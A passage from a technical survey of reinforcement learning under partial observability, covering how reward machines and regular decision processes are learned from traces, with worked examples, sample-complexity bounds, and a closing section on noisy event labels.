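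The "optimal" machine has three states. In the first, the best policy is to press the button, which moves the machine to the second state. There the agent goes to the blue room and eats the cookie if it finds one. If the room is empty, the machine moves to its third state, and the agent goes to the green room. Following these three policies in turn is optimal for the whole task. However, the machine works only for an agent that always checks the blue room first. If the agent checks the green room first and finds nothing, the machine stays in its second state, so it doesn't record that the green room is empty.

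The perfect machine has four states: there is no cookie, the cookie is in one of the two rooms, it is in the green room, or it is in the blue room. These correspond to the four beliefs an agent can reach about the cookie. Seeing an empty blue room, for example, rules out every state with a cookie there, so the belief update puts all the probability on the green room.

Toro Icarte and colleagues look for perfect machines because they consider it computationally impractical to search directly for "optimal" ones. Optimal machines can be smaller and still support the best behaviour, but comparing two candidates would require computing an optimal policy for each.

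### Perfect reward machines

Let xₜ be the machine's state at step t, so that x₀ = u₀ and xₜ = δ(xₜ₋₁, L(oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)). A reward machine is *perfect* for a POMDP and a labelling function if, for every history that any policy can produce,

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, xₜ, aₜ)

Once the agent knows the current observation and machine state, the rest of the history does not improve its predictions of the next observation and reward.

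Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that if an agent can reach only finitely many belief states, a perfect machine exists for some labelling function. Their proof uses a machine with one state per belief and a vocabulary with one proposition for each action-observation pair. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a perfect machine for the vocabulary the agent has. Without the proposition for pressing the button, for example, no machine could track whether there is a cookie. The theorem also does not apply when the agent can reach infinitely many beliefs. This would happen if a glance into a room were wrong 10% of the time, because each further glance would shift the odds by a factor of nine.

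A second theorem states that any optimal policy over pairs of an observation and the perfect machine's state is also optimal for the POMDP. This holds because the pairs predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does, so remembering more of the history cannot improve the policy.

The converse is false, as the three-state machine shows. A perfect machine can also need memory that is irrelevant to the task. If the green room had a clock, the machine would have to keep track of the time while the agent was elsewhere, and a clock face with twelve positions could multiply the number of states by twelve.

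### Scoring a machine by the labels that can come next

Testing the definition directly would require a model that predicts observations, which may be images. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a cheaper condition that every perfect machine must meet, which concerns only which labels are possible. For a machine state u and a label ℓ, let N(u, ℓ) be the set of labels that ever follow ℓ in the traces while the machine is in u. The learner looks for a machine with at most a given number of states that minimizes

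Σ log |N(xₜ, ℓₜ)|

summed over all steps of all traces. This is the cost of predicting the next label by treating every member of N as equally likely, since each then has probability 1/|N|.

For a small example, write h for the hallway, p for pressing the button, b and g for an empty blue or green room, and B and G for a blue or green room with a cookie. Leave out the other labels, and suppose that the agent stops when it sees the cookie. It has collected four traces:

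h, p, h, b, h, G

h, p, h, g, h, B

h, p, h, B

h, p, h, G

Only the hallway is ever followed by more than one label, so it accounts for the entire cost:

| Machine | Labels that can follow h | Steps affected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | p, b, g, B, G | 10 | 10 ln 5 ≈ 16.1 |
| "Optimal" | b, g, B, G in the second state | 5 | 5 ln 4 ≈ 6.9 |
| Perfect | b, g, B, G before any room is checked | 4 | 4 ln 4 ≈ 5.5 |

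The last two machines differ on the second trace. After an empty green room, the perfect machine allows only B, while the "optimal" machine is still in its second state and allows all four. No machine can have a lower objective value on this sample, because the traces are identical until they diverge.

With unlimited traces from a policy that keeps trying every action, any perfect machine within the size limit minimizes this objective. The objective does not include the machine's rewards, so when the agent needs them, it uses the average reward it has observed for each machine state and label.

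### Searching, relearning and sharing experience

The 2019 paper minimizes the objective with Tabu search, which starts from a random machine. At each step, the search evaluates every machine that differs from the current one by a single transition, then moves to the best of them, even if it is worse than the current machine. The search cannot revisit recent machines, which keeps it from immediately returning to the same local minimum. A machine with ten states and twelve labels has 120 transitions that could each lead to nine other states, so each step would evaluate 1,080 machines. On a million steps of experience, 100 steps of Tabu search took under two and a half minutes with 62 parallel workers.

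The agent first acts at random to collect traces and learns an initial machine from them. It then learns a policy over pairs of observation and machine state. Whenever the next label is not in N(u, ℓ) for the current u and ℓ, the agent adds the trace to its sample and searches again. It adopts the new machine only if it has a lower objective value, and then relearns its policy from scratch.

The agent can learn its policy with an ordinary deep Q-learning method or a deep version of QRM. QRM normally shares every experience among all machine states, but this must change under partial observability because the machine state carries information about what will happen next. For example, the agent cannot enter the green room and see a cookie when the cookie is in the blue room. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore update the value function of a state u only if the observed label is in N(u, ℓ).

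This rule removes impossible experiences, but the remaining ones can still occur with misleading frequency. Once the agent knows the cookie is in the green room, it finds one there every time. Those successes are also possible in the state where the cookie could be in either room, so the agent uses them to update that state's values too, and may expect a cookie in the green room more often than it should. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that their rule only partially solves the problem.

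### Results in three domains

They tested the method in the cookie domain and two others with the same layout. In the symbol domain, the orange room shows one of three symbols and possibly an arrow. These tell the agent what symbol to visit and in which room. Visiting the correct one earns a reward of 1, and visiting a wrong one earns −1. In the 2-keys domain, to reach a coffee, the agent has to open two doors, each with a different key. It can carry only one key at a time, and the keys start in random rooms. In all three domains, actions fail 5% of the time.

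The learned machines could have up to ten states, and the agent collected its first traces by taking 200,000 random steps. The baselines were A3C, ACER and PPO, each with an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), and a deep Q-network (DDQN) that received the last ten observations. All four also received the output of the labelling function, so they had the same event detectors as the machine learner. The LSTM methods had at least 30 runs per domain, each with a randomly chosen network size and learning rate.

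The plots favour the baselines, because they show the median of 30 runs for the learned machines but the best run at each point for everything else. Even so, the learned machines came close to optimal performance in the cookie and symbol domains, while the baselines did better than random behaviour but made little progress in any domain. In the 2-keys domain, QRM did considerably better than DDQN when both used the same kind of learned machine.

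To find out why, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave both algorithms a perfect hand-written machine with seven states. The DDQN agent, which used one network for all machine states, spent a lot of time pushing against the second door without a key. It had learned that being near the coffee was valuable and applied this too broadly. After a million training steps, it needed 102 steps to solve the task, against 83 for the QRM agent. Some of the method's success therefore comes from splitting the policy by machine state, not from memory alone.

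Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, extended this work, and a journal version followed in 2023. They added an integer programming model, a constraint programming model and a simple local search that starts again from a random machine whenever no neighbour is better. They also merged traces with a common beginning into a tree and deleted immediate repetitions of a label, which shortened a million steps in the cookie domain to about 49,000 labels. With ten minutes per problem, the average costs for the 2-keys domain with up to ten states were:

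| Steps of experience | Integer programming | Constraint programming | Local search with restarts | Tabu search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 184 | 152 | 145 | 157 |
| 100,000 | 3,746 | 2,364 | 2,211 | 2,238 |
| 1,000,000 | 38,087 | 29,065 | 23,353 | 23,559 |

The exact solvers do best on small samples but run out of time on large ones. Across 120 problems, local search with restarts found the best machine, or tied for it, in 85 cases, and Tabu search did so in 28. The better machines led to better policies, and the agent now reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain. QRM was less stable with the machines from Tabu search, probably because QRM relies more heavily on the machine being right.

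The same experiments show a risk of overfitting when the sample is small. Four states are enough for a perfect machine in the cookie domain. Yet with 1,000 steps of experience, raising the limit from five states to ten lowered the best average objective value (lower is better) from 12.6 to 6.5. With a million steps, the same change lowered the value for local search only slightly, from 26,462.6 to 26,461.7. The extra states learned from 1,000 steps were almost certainly fitting accidents of the sample, and only the limit on states discourages this.

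### The gravity domain

More data does not help with every mistake. Toro Icarte and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which the agent earns a reward for eating a cookie, but an invisible force pulls it down, so it usually moves down when it tries to move up. A button turns the force off or on. The best plan is to press the button and then go to the cookie.

The vocabulary has two propositions, for pressing the button and eating the cookie. A perfect machine needs two states, force on and force off, and each press of the button switches between them. But the force only makes the cookie harder to reach. Whether it is on or off, the agent may press the button next, eat the cookie next or do neither, so the sets of possible next labels are the same in both states. A one-state machine therefore scores the same as the perfect one, even with unlimited data. The relearning trigger does not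 help either, because the agent never sees a label that the one-state machine ruled out.

Minimizing the objective is thus necessary but not sufficient for a perfect machine. Even if the search found the two-state machine, the rule for sharing experience would fail because every label is possible in both states. The agent would use its failed attempts to climb against the force to update its values for when the force is off.

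The example also weakens the conclusion by Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) that Tabu search found perfect machines in most runs. They drew it because the learned machines usually scored at least as well on the search objective as a hand-written perfect one, but in the gravity domain a useless machine would also score that well. The good policies in the cookie and symbol domains are stronger evidence that the machines there were adequate.

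One possible fix is to compare how often each label occurs instead of whether it occurs at all. But those frequencies depend on the agent's behaviour as well as the environment, so the learner would have to account for the agent's actions. Methods for regular decision processes, the subject of the next section, work with such probabilities.

### A separate machine for transitions

Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons an agent may need memory. The reward may depend on the past, and so may the next observation. In their example, the agent has to fetch a key from one room, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in a third room. The smallest reward machine has two states, which record whether the agent has reached the toilet. They don't record whether the agent has the key, even though the agent can't enter the locked room without one.

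A transition machine fills this gap. Like a reward machine, it changes state on labels, but it outputs the next observation, given the current observation and action. In this example it needs two states, one for having the key and one for not having it. The agent then learns a policy over triples of observation, reward-machine state and transition-machine state. Because separate machines model rewards and observations, the learner can look for the smallest machine of each kind without risking one that is useless as memory.

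The reward learner receives the transition machine's state as an extra observation because the reward machine might otherwise end up tracking the history that affects transitions as well as the history that affects rewards. If the agent were rewarded for entering the locked room, for example, the same attempt to go through the door would sometimes earn the reward and sometimes not, depending only on whether the agent had the key. Without the transition machine's state, the reward itself could appear to depend on history.

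Whether this solves the gravity problem depends on how the force works. A transition machine predicts observations for each action, so it can detect changes that leave the set of possible labels the same. Suppose the force always turned "up" into "down" in the column below the cookie, but the agent could still reach the cookie by a detour. The possible labels would be the same with the force on or off, so the 2019 objective would again not distinguish the two cases. Wu and colleagues' learner could not merge the states before and after the button press, because "up" in the same cell would lead to different cells. Given suitable traces, it would find the right machine.

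In the original gravity domain, however, "up" only *usually* fails. Even while the force stays on, the same action in the same cell sometimes leads up and sometimes down, and no transition machine with a single fixed output can reproduce that. The method of Wu and colleagues therefore does not resolve the counterexample as it was posed. They restrict it to deterministic environments and suggest probabilistic automata as a possible extension. The restriction also excludes the three domains of the 2019 experiments, which have unreliable actions and randomly placed objects.

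Wu and colleagues also do not compare their method with the 2019 one, arguing that the speed and quality of a local search depend only on its settings. The inference times given earlier for their method were measured on traces from a random agent, 275 on the 3 by 3 grid and 6,000 on the 5 by 5 grid, with an average length of 258 steps.

Accuracy is reported as the sizes of the learned machines and how well an agent did with them, not as an error rate on new traces. Even with 10,000 traces, the reward machine learned for the 25 by 25 grid had two states, one fewer than the machine used to generate the grid. The missing state may be the final one, in which the agent never has to act. The agent still converged to an optimal policy, so the smaller machine apparently did no harm.

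### Stronger neural memories

The neural baselines in the 2019 experiments date from 2016 and 2017, and newer networks might do better. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested five kinds of recurrent memory with and without a bonus for exploring. In one environment, the agent has to find an invisible path, and every step off the path sends it back to its starting position. It succeeds only if it remembers what it has already tried. The success rates were:

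| Memory | No bonus | With an exploration bonus (E3B) |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 |

Without the bonus, the newer networks performed almost as poorly as the LSTM. In a second environment, where the agent has to remember an object and later choose the matching branch of a junction, the bonus raised the LSTM's performance from chance level by 48 percentage points. A recurrent network's poor results can therefore come from poor exploration as much as from poor memory, and the 2019 paper does not mention any exploration bonus for its baselines.

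Malegaonkar and colleagues also describe a kind of task in which an automaton can reproduce the expected return without recording the history that the agent needs. In such a task, the reward gives the network no direct signal about what to remember. The cookie domain is one example, since the naive machine reproduces its rewards without memory. The 2019 learner avoids this problem by training its memory to predict labels, while the LSTM baselines learned what to remember from the reward. Some of the 2019 learner's advantage may come from this extra training signal, which a neural network could also use.

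Newer networks are not always better in reinforcement learning. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) reports that replacing a GRU with a transformer or a state-space model lowered performance in every case tested. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the impact of transformers in this field as modest, and attributes this to their lack of recurrence and the computing resources that attention needs over long histories. According to *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most research on neural memory has aimed to keep information for longer. The cookie domain also requires the agent to discard information, because each press of the button makes what it knew about the last cookie useless.

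Malegaonkar and colleagues did not test a learned reward machine, and no direct comparison between one and these newer networks seems to have appeared. A fair test would give both methods the same labels, the same exploration and the same task of predicting what comes next. The 2019 results show that learned machines beat LSTMs trained on reward alone, but how they would compare with the best neural memories of 2026 is still unknown.

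## Regular decision processes and guarantees from finite samples

A learner has to compare probabilities to detect the invisible force in the gravity domain. This comparison works in regular decision processes (RDPs), a class of environments for which theorems bound the amount of data a learner needs.

### A finite automaton behind the dynamics

Brafman and De Giacomo (2019), in *Regular Decision Processes*, introduced RDPs for environments whose dynamics and rewards both depend on the past. The dependence has to be regular, which means that a finite automaton can keep track of everything in the history that matters. The automaton reads each action and the observation that follows. If it is in state qₜ at step t, then

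Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | history, aₜ) = θ(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | qₜ, aₜ) and qₜ₊₁ = τ(qₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

The function τ gives a single next state, while θ is a probability distribution. The learner sees actions, observations and rewards but knows neither function.

With a reward machine, only the reward depends on the machine state, whereas in a regular decision process the effects of actions can also depend on the history. *Learning and Solving Regular Decision Processes* (Abadi and Brafman, 2020) gives an example in which an agent moves through a 4 by 4 maze, sees which cell it is in and earns a reward at a goal cell. Its orientation turns by 90° after every three actions, so "up" leads up at first and sideways later. A one-state reward machine reproduces the rewards, because they depend only on the cell. Predicting where an action leads requires an automaton that counts actions modulo 12, three for each of four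 orientations.

Every RDP is also a POMDP whose hidden state, q, is a regular function of the history, as Brafman and De Giacomo describe it in a later article of the same name. An agent that knows τ can therefore work out q exactly and solve an ordinary MDP over the automaton's states. In a general POMDP, the history gives the agent only a belief about the hidden state.

The cookie domain is still an RDP because the agent can reach only four beliefs about the cookie. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) includes those four beliefs in the automaton's state. If the agent's glances were unreliable, it could reach infinitely many beliefs, and no finite automaton would predict the next observation exactly. When episodes have limited length, some finite automaton can always make exact predictions, but it may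 need almost as many states as there are histories.

### What the guarantee promises

The convergence proofs in earlier sections apply in the limit of infinitely many episodes. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee instead bounds the number of steps or episodes the learner needs. The user chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. Within the bound, the learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, at least 95% of runs should end with a policy whose expected return is at most 0.1 below the optimum.

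*Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) requires the number of steps to be polynomial in 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and several quantities that describe the environment. These include the number of automaton states, the number of actions, the largest reward, and measures of how rare some states are and how much they resemble each other. The measures of rarity and resemblance matter most.

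### Merging histories with the same future

The main method relies on the fact that all histories leading to the same automaton state have the same probability distribution over what happens next, if the agent follows a fixed policy from there on. The policy can depend on the history only through the automaton state. Otherwise, two histories that lead to the same state could have different futures merely because the agent behaves differently after them.

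Under such a policy, an RDP becomes a probabilistic automaton, which generates a random symbol from each state and then moves to a definite next state. Cipollone and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm for learning these automata, AdaCT, to episodes of H steps. Their version, AdaCT-H, builds the automaton one time step at a time:

1. Start with one state and assign every recorded episode to it.
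2. Extend each current state by every action and observation to get candidate states. Give each candidate the remainders of the episodes that pass through it.
3. Accept the candidate with the most data as a new state.
4. Compare each remaining candidate with the new states. If its futures differ from those of all of them, accept it as another state. Otherwise, merge it with a state it resembles and pool their data.

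RPNI blocks a merge when two traces contradict each other. In a random environment, two different futures prove nothing, so AdaCT-H uses a statistical test. It compares the estimated probabilities of every possible beginning of the future and takes the largest difference. The candidates count as different if this is at least

√( 2 log(8(ARO)^ℓ / δ) / m )

where A, R and O are the numbers of actions, rewards and observations, ℓ is the number of steps left, and m is the number of recorded futures in the smaller group.

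Abadi and Brafman's rotating bandit shows how this works. There are two arms. At first, the left one wins with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.2, and the two probabilities swap after every win. If the agent chooses arms at random, these are the probabilities of the next step:

| Next step | After a first-step loss | After a first-step win |
|---|---|---|
| left, win | 0.45 | 0.10 |
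| left, loss | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| right, win | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| right, loss | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Which arm the agent played first makes no difference, so with enough data AdaCT-H merges the two histories that end in a win into one state and the two that end in a loss into another.

### How rare or similar states inflate the sample

The largest difference between the columns of that table is 0.35, and longer futures do not increase it. This number is the *distinguishability* μ of the bandit under random play. In general, each pair of states has a future whose probability differs most between the two states, and μ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

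Suppose nine steps remain, each with two possible actions, observations and rewards, and δ in the test is 0.05. The threshold falls to 0.35 only when the smaller group has about 390 recorded futures. The rarest first step, a loss on the left arm, occurs in 5% of episodes, so the learner needs about 7,800 episodes. With fewer episodes, it may merge that history with the wrong state, because it merges whenever the test finds no difference.

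The required sample size grows with 1/μ². If the arms won with probabilities 0.56 and 0.54, μ would be 0.01, and the threshold would fall to that value only at about 480,000 futures.

Ronca and De Giacomo define *reachability* ρ as the smallest nonzero probability of reaching a given state within n random actions, where n is the number of automaton states. Suppose a task has ten subgoals in a fixed order, and an agent that acts at random has a one-in-four chance of completing each one before the episode ends. The agent reaches the final state in about one episode in a million. It would need about 400 million episodes to collect 390 futures from that state, even if the state were as easy to recognize as the bandit's states.

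### From the first learner to the first bounds

Abadi and Brafman presented the first learning algorithm for RDPs but gave no guarantee for it. The algorithm groups histories whose estimated distributions over the next observation are similar, uses the groups as output labels, and runs a state-merging program to find a machine that reproduces those labels. A planner based on random simulations then chooses the actions, and the agent repeats the cycle with new data.

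They tested it on three two-armed bandits and the rotating maze, where the goal was five steps from the start. The version that used its current machine to guide exploration found near-optimal policies overall and did much better than R-max, which ignores the history. But the machines had many more states than necessary. After 150,000 steps, the average distance between the predicted and true distributions was about 0.1 in the bandits and 0.19 in the maze, on a scale from 0 to √2. *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (Lenaers and van Otterlo, 2021) continued this experimental work with incremental online learning.

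Ronca and De Giacomo point out that the method relies on statistics for single histories, which can be extremely rare. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with two rows and m columns. An enemy in each column stands in the top or the bottom cell, and the probabilities of the two positions swap whenever the agent hits an enemy. If no outcome has a probability above 0.8, any particular history of 100 columns has a probability of at most about one in five billion. The automaton has only two states per column, so a learner that merges histories during learning can collect plenty of data for each state.

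Their own algorithm does this. The agent acts at random and stops each episode with a small probability, AdaCT learns a probabilistic automaton from the episodes, and a standard planning method solves the resulting MDP. Given an upper bound n̂ on the number of automaton states, the expected number of actions is at most

Õ( (|A| n̂ |Σ| / (ρη)) · ( 1/μ² + n̂² |Σ|² |A|² R²ₘₐₓ / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²) ) )

Here |A| is the number of actions, |Σ| is the number of possible combinations of action, observation and reward, Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward, and η is the smallest nonzero probability of any observation. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The 1/μ² term comes from telling the states apart, and the other term comes from estimating their probabilities accurately enough to plan.

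For the rotating bandit with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first term of the bound is about 1,600 actions and the second is about 5 × 10¹². Abadi and Brafman's learner had learned a usable model of the same bandit after 150,000 steps, so the bound is far too pessimistic to predict how much data an easy problem needs.

Without an upper bound on the number of states, the learner has to try larger and larger values, and the proven bound grows with 1/μ¹⁰ and 1/ρ⁵. Halving μ then multiplies the term containing 1/μ¹⁰ by 1,024. These exponents may come from the proof, but Ronca and De Giacomo show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no algorithm can have a polynomial guarantee that leaves out any parameter on their list.

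*Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo, 2022) continued the online work. A Markov abstraction maps histories to a finite set of states that behave like an MDP, as the automaton of an RDP does. Later papers disagree about what this work established. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) counts it among the first online algorithms with sample guarantees, but describes it as effective only in small environments. Cipollone and colleagues (2023) wrote that only the 2021 paper had given complexity bounds for online learning.

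### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, the learner works from a fixed set of episodes that it did not collect. The RegORL method of Cipollone and colleagues splits this dataset in half. It runs AdaCT-H on the first half to learn an automaton, then replaces the observations in the second half with the automaton's states. The second half is now data from an ordinary MDP, so any offline algorithm for MDPs can compute the policy.

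The guarantee makes two assumptions about the policy that produced the data. It must take every action in every automaton state with positive probability, and its distinguishability must be at least some μ₀ > 0. AdaCT-H then finds the smallest correct automaton with high probability from

Õ( √H / (d_min · μ₀) )

episodes, where d_min is the probability of the rarest combination of time step, state, action and observation that can occur.

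The factor 1/μ₀ looks too optimistic when μ₀ is small. AdaCT-H's threshold falls to μ₀ only when the smaller group has on the order of 1/μ₀² recorded futures. A better test could not avoid this in general, because distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes on the order of 10,000 tosses, not 100. The 1/μ² factor in Ronca and De Giacomo's bound is a safer guide to the sample size needed.

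With one existing MDP algorithm, the second half of the data needs about H³QC*/ε² episodes, where Q is the number of automaton states. The *concentrability* coefficient C* measures how well the data cover what an optimal policy would do. If an optimal policy takes a certain step in half of all episodes and the recorded policy takes it in 1%, C* is at least 50.

A variant of AdaCT-H learns only the states that the recorded policy is likely to reach. It doesn't need every action to appear in the data, and its bound depends on C* instead of d_min.

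Cipollone and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For suitable values of the parameters, there are RDPs on which every algorithm fails with probability at least 1/4 unless the number of episodes is at least on the order of

H/μ₀ + C*H²/ε²

The upper and lower bounds do not quite match because μ₀ has a different meaning in each. In the lower bound, it is the sum of the differences over all possible futures, which can be much larger than the largest single difference. The paper proves these results but does not test the algorithm.

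### Comparing patterns instead of exact sequences

Deb and colleagues demonstrate the gap between the two measures with a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction. The first observation shows whether the goal is above or below the junction, and the rest of the corridor looks the same in both cases. From halfway along, an agent that acts at random can reveal which case it is in only by wandering back to the start or on to a goal cell.

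The agent can wander back in many ways, but AdaCT-H compares one exact sequence of actions and observations at a time. Deb and colleagues give the best such sequence a probability of 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64, which would be correct for two equally likely actions. With the maze's four actions, it would be 0.25⁶, or 1 in 4,096. Each extra step then divides μ by four and multiplies the required sample size by sixteen.

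Their solution is to compare the probabilities of whole sets of futures. For a chosen collection 𝒳 of such sets, called languages, the distance between two distributions p and p′ is

L(p, p′) = max over X in 𝒳 of | p(X) − p′(X) |

One set could contain every future in which the agent sees the starting observation for "goal above" again. In a long episode, the set's probability is close to 1 from one state and 0 from the other, however long the corridor is.

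The simplest collection contains patterns such as "this reward occurs at some point" or "the next action is this one". It has few patterns, so the test is fast, but the guarantee requires the collection to separate every pair of states. The simplest collection can't express "coffee comes before mail", for instance, so a learner using it could merge two states that differ only in that order.

Deb and colleagues compared this with AdaCT-H on exact sequences, using compressed counts to save memory, and with FlexFringe, a state-merging program without guarantees. Each cell gives the number of automaton states, the average reward and the learning time:

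| Domain | Steps per episode | FlexFringe | Exact sequences | Simple patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5 | 11; 1.0; 0.03 s | 11; 1.0; 0.3 s | 11; 1.0; 0.01 s |
| T-maze | 5 | 29; 0.0; 0.11 s | 104; 4.0; 10.1 s | 18; 4.0; 0.26 s |
| Cookie | 9 | 220; 1.0; 0.36 s | 116; 1.0; 6.05 s | 91; 1.0; 0.08 s |
| Cheese | 6 | 669; 0.69; 19.3 s | 1,158; 0.40; 207 s | 326; 0.81; 2.2 s |
| Mini-hall | 15 | 897; 0.33; 25.8 s | over 1,800 s | 5,134; 0.91; 23.9 s |

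Simple patterns gave the best reward, or tied for it, in every domain. However, the problems are small, with episodes of at most 15 steps, and the automata are large for such problems. The perfect reward machine for the cookie domain has four states, while the smallest automaton here has 91, partly because the states in this model also count time steps and record what the agent currently sees.

A later version by the same group, Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes*, also uses language metrics.

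### Data that cannot separate two models

No amount of data can distinguish two models if the recorded policy never takes the actions that would reveal how they differ. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) gives the example of a freight planner who avoids a lane for one period after each late delivery. In one model of the lane, lateness carries over into the next period, and in another it does not. The planner never ships when the models disagree, so both fit the records equally well, and a Bayesian who started with even odds between them would still have even odds after a million shipments.

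Murjani and Patel's algorithm, PEC, checks for this problem given two candidate models and the policy. It runs both automata side by side and, at every pair of states the policy can reach, checks whether the models assign different probabilities to the result of any action the policy uses. If they never do, the data cannot distinguish the models. Otherwise, PEC returns the nearest pair and action where they differ. Running it again with a policy that allows more actions can therefore identify an experiment that would distinguish them.

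PEC's running time is proportional to the number of state pairs times the number of actions times the number of observations. It checked a case with about a million state pairs in 4.65 seconds. Its results matched those of a brute-force comparison on all 3,700 pairs of small models that Murjani and Patel tried.

They also computed μ₀ for a T-maze, two of Abadi and Brafman's bandits and a smaller version of the rotating maze. It was exactly zero in three of the four, so the offline guarantee did not apply to the data from those three. μ₀ was positive in all four when the policy included the experiment that PEC identified.

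This failure can occur only if the policy leaves out some action in some state. If it tries every action in every state, any two states that really differ produce some future with different probabilities, so μ₀ is positive. The first assumption of Cipollone and colleagues therefore excludes these three cases. When the policy does try every action, the more likely problem is that μ₀ is positive but tiny.

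Planned experiments help most when random exploration is unlikely to produce the actions that distinguish the models. In the four small environments, where the models first differ after two to four steps, planned experiments did no better than random exploration. Murjani and Patel then used a corridor where the distinguishing action comes at the end. With 25 trajectories and a depth of eight, data from random exploration favoured the true model by a factor of about 2.5 on average, while data from the planned experiment favoured it by about 10¹⁵.

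PEC answers the question only for two given models. It remains open whether a dataset is enough to identify one automaton among all those up to a certain size.

### Why the hardness results still hold

Finding a smallest consistent machine is NP-complete for arbitrary samples, including ones with gaps. The polynomial bounds are compatible with this result because they apply to samples that come from the environment and are large enough to contain many futures from every state that matters.

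The cryptographic hardness results apply to random samples too, but the bounds are polynomial in 1/μ and 1/ρ, which can be exponentially large. For example, an environment could show a series of random bits, followed by a last observation that depends on whether an unknown subset of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The environment sometimes flips this answer. An automaton for this environment is small because it only needs to track the position and whether the count so far is odd or even.

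When 40 bits remain, the "odd" and "even" states differ only in how the final answer relates to those bits. Each series of 40 bits has probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so μ is at most about 10⁻¹² and 1/μ² is at least 10²⁴. The difference summed over all series does not shrink in this way, and the part of Cipollone and colleagues' lower bound that comes from this kind of task grows only in proportion to H. A modest number of episodes can therefore contain enough information to identify the subset, but nobody knows an efficient way to extract it. Ronca and De Giacomo assume that no efficient way exists when they prove that a polynomial guarantee must depend on μ.

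## Noisy event labels and random rewards

Most reward machine learners assume that labels are always correct and that the same history always gives the same reward. Label noise occurs when a detector misreports an event, for example by missing the coffee that the agent has just picked up. With reward noise, the labels are correct but the reward for the same history varies, so one delivery might give 0.9 and the next 1.1.

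### The effect of one false label

Take the coffee task with labels c and o, leaving out empty labels and decorations. The agent has two correct traces:

c, o pays 0, 1

o, o pays 0, 0

The usual two-state machine fits both. Now the agent visits the office, crosses an ordinary cell where the detector wrongly reports coffee, and returns to the office:

o, c, o pays 0, 0, 0

No two-state machine fits all three traces. The first o cannot lead back to start, because c, o would then earn the reward. It cannot lead to carrying either, because the second trace would then end in a reward. An exact learner therefore adds a third state, in which a single coffee is no longer enough to earn the reward.

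Later the agent makes the same trip with a real coffee and gets rewards 0, 0, 1 for the labels o, c, o. The same label sequence now has two different reward sequences, so no machine of any size fits the sample. This happens quickly, because a coffee detector that gives a false alarm on 1% of steps produces about five false coffees in a 500-step episode.

### How much a detector's report is worth

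*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presented Prob-IRM, which adapts ISA to unreliable detectors. Parać and colleagues revised it in 2026, replacing tables of values with neural networks. In both versions, each proposition has its own detector. A detector's *sensitivity* is the probability that it fires when the event occurs, and its *specificity* is the probability that it does not fire when the event does not occur.

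Suppose both are 0.99 and coffee machines occupy 2 of the 108 cells, so the prior probability of coffee is 2/108. If the detector fires, Bayes' rule gives

P(coffee | report) = (0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

Coffee is in so few cells that false alarms from the other 106 make up about a third of all coffee reports. The office occupies only one cell, so a report from an equally good office detector would be right 48% of the time.

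This prior treats every cell as equally likely, which suits a wandering agent better than one that goes straight to a coffee machine. If one step in ten ended at a coffee machine, the same report would be right 92% of the time. A fixed prior therefore makes the agent trust its detectors too little once its policy improves.

The experiments use "sensor confidence" levels of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Parać and colleagues explained in 2024 that these levels are posterior probabilities, like the 0.65 above, rather than detector accuracies, although the 2026 paper describes 0.8 as a 20% error rate. With two coffee machines in 108 cells, a confidence of 0.8 requires a detector that errs on only about one step in 210. The detector in the worked example errs on one step in 100, so it is noisier than any coffee detector in the main 2026 experiments.

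### Sampled traces and weighted examples

Prob-IRM records a probability for every proposition at every step. It uses these probabilities to sample ten ordinary traces per episode, deciding at random whether each proposition occurred at each step. It then deletes empty labels and immediate repetitions from the traces.

Suppose an episode ended in success after one coffee report with probability 0.65 and one office report with probability 0.9. Ignoring the small probabilities at other steps, the samples would be:

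| Sampled trace | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| c, o | 58.5% |
| o | 31.5% |
| c | 6.5% |
| no events | 3.5% |

All of them count as successes, so almost a third of the samples suggest that the office alone is enough. ISA would have to explain every one. Prob-IRM keeps ISA's logic encoding but gives each example a finite penalty, and ILASP looks for the machine that minimizes

length of the rules + penalties of the unexplained examples

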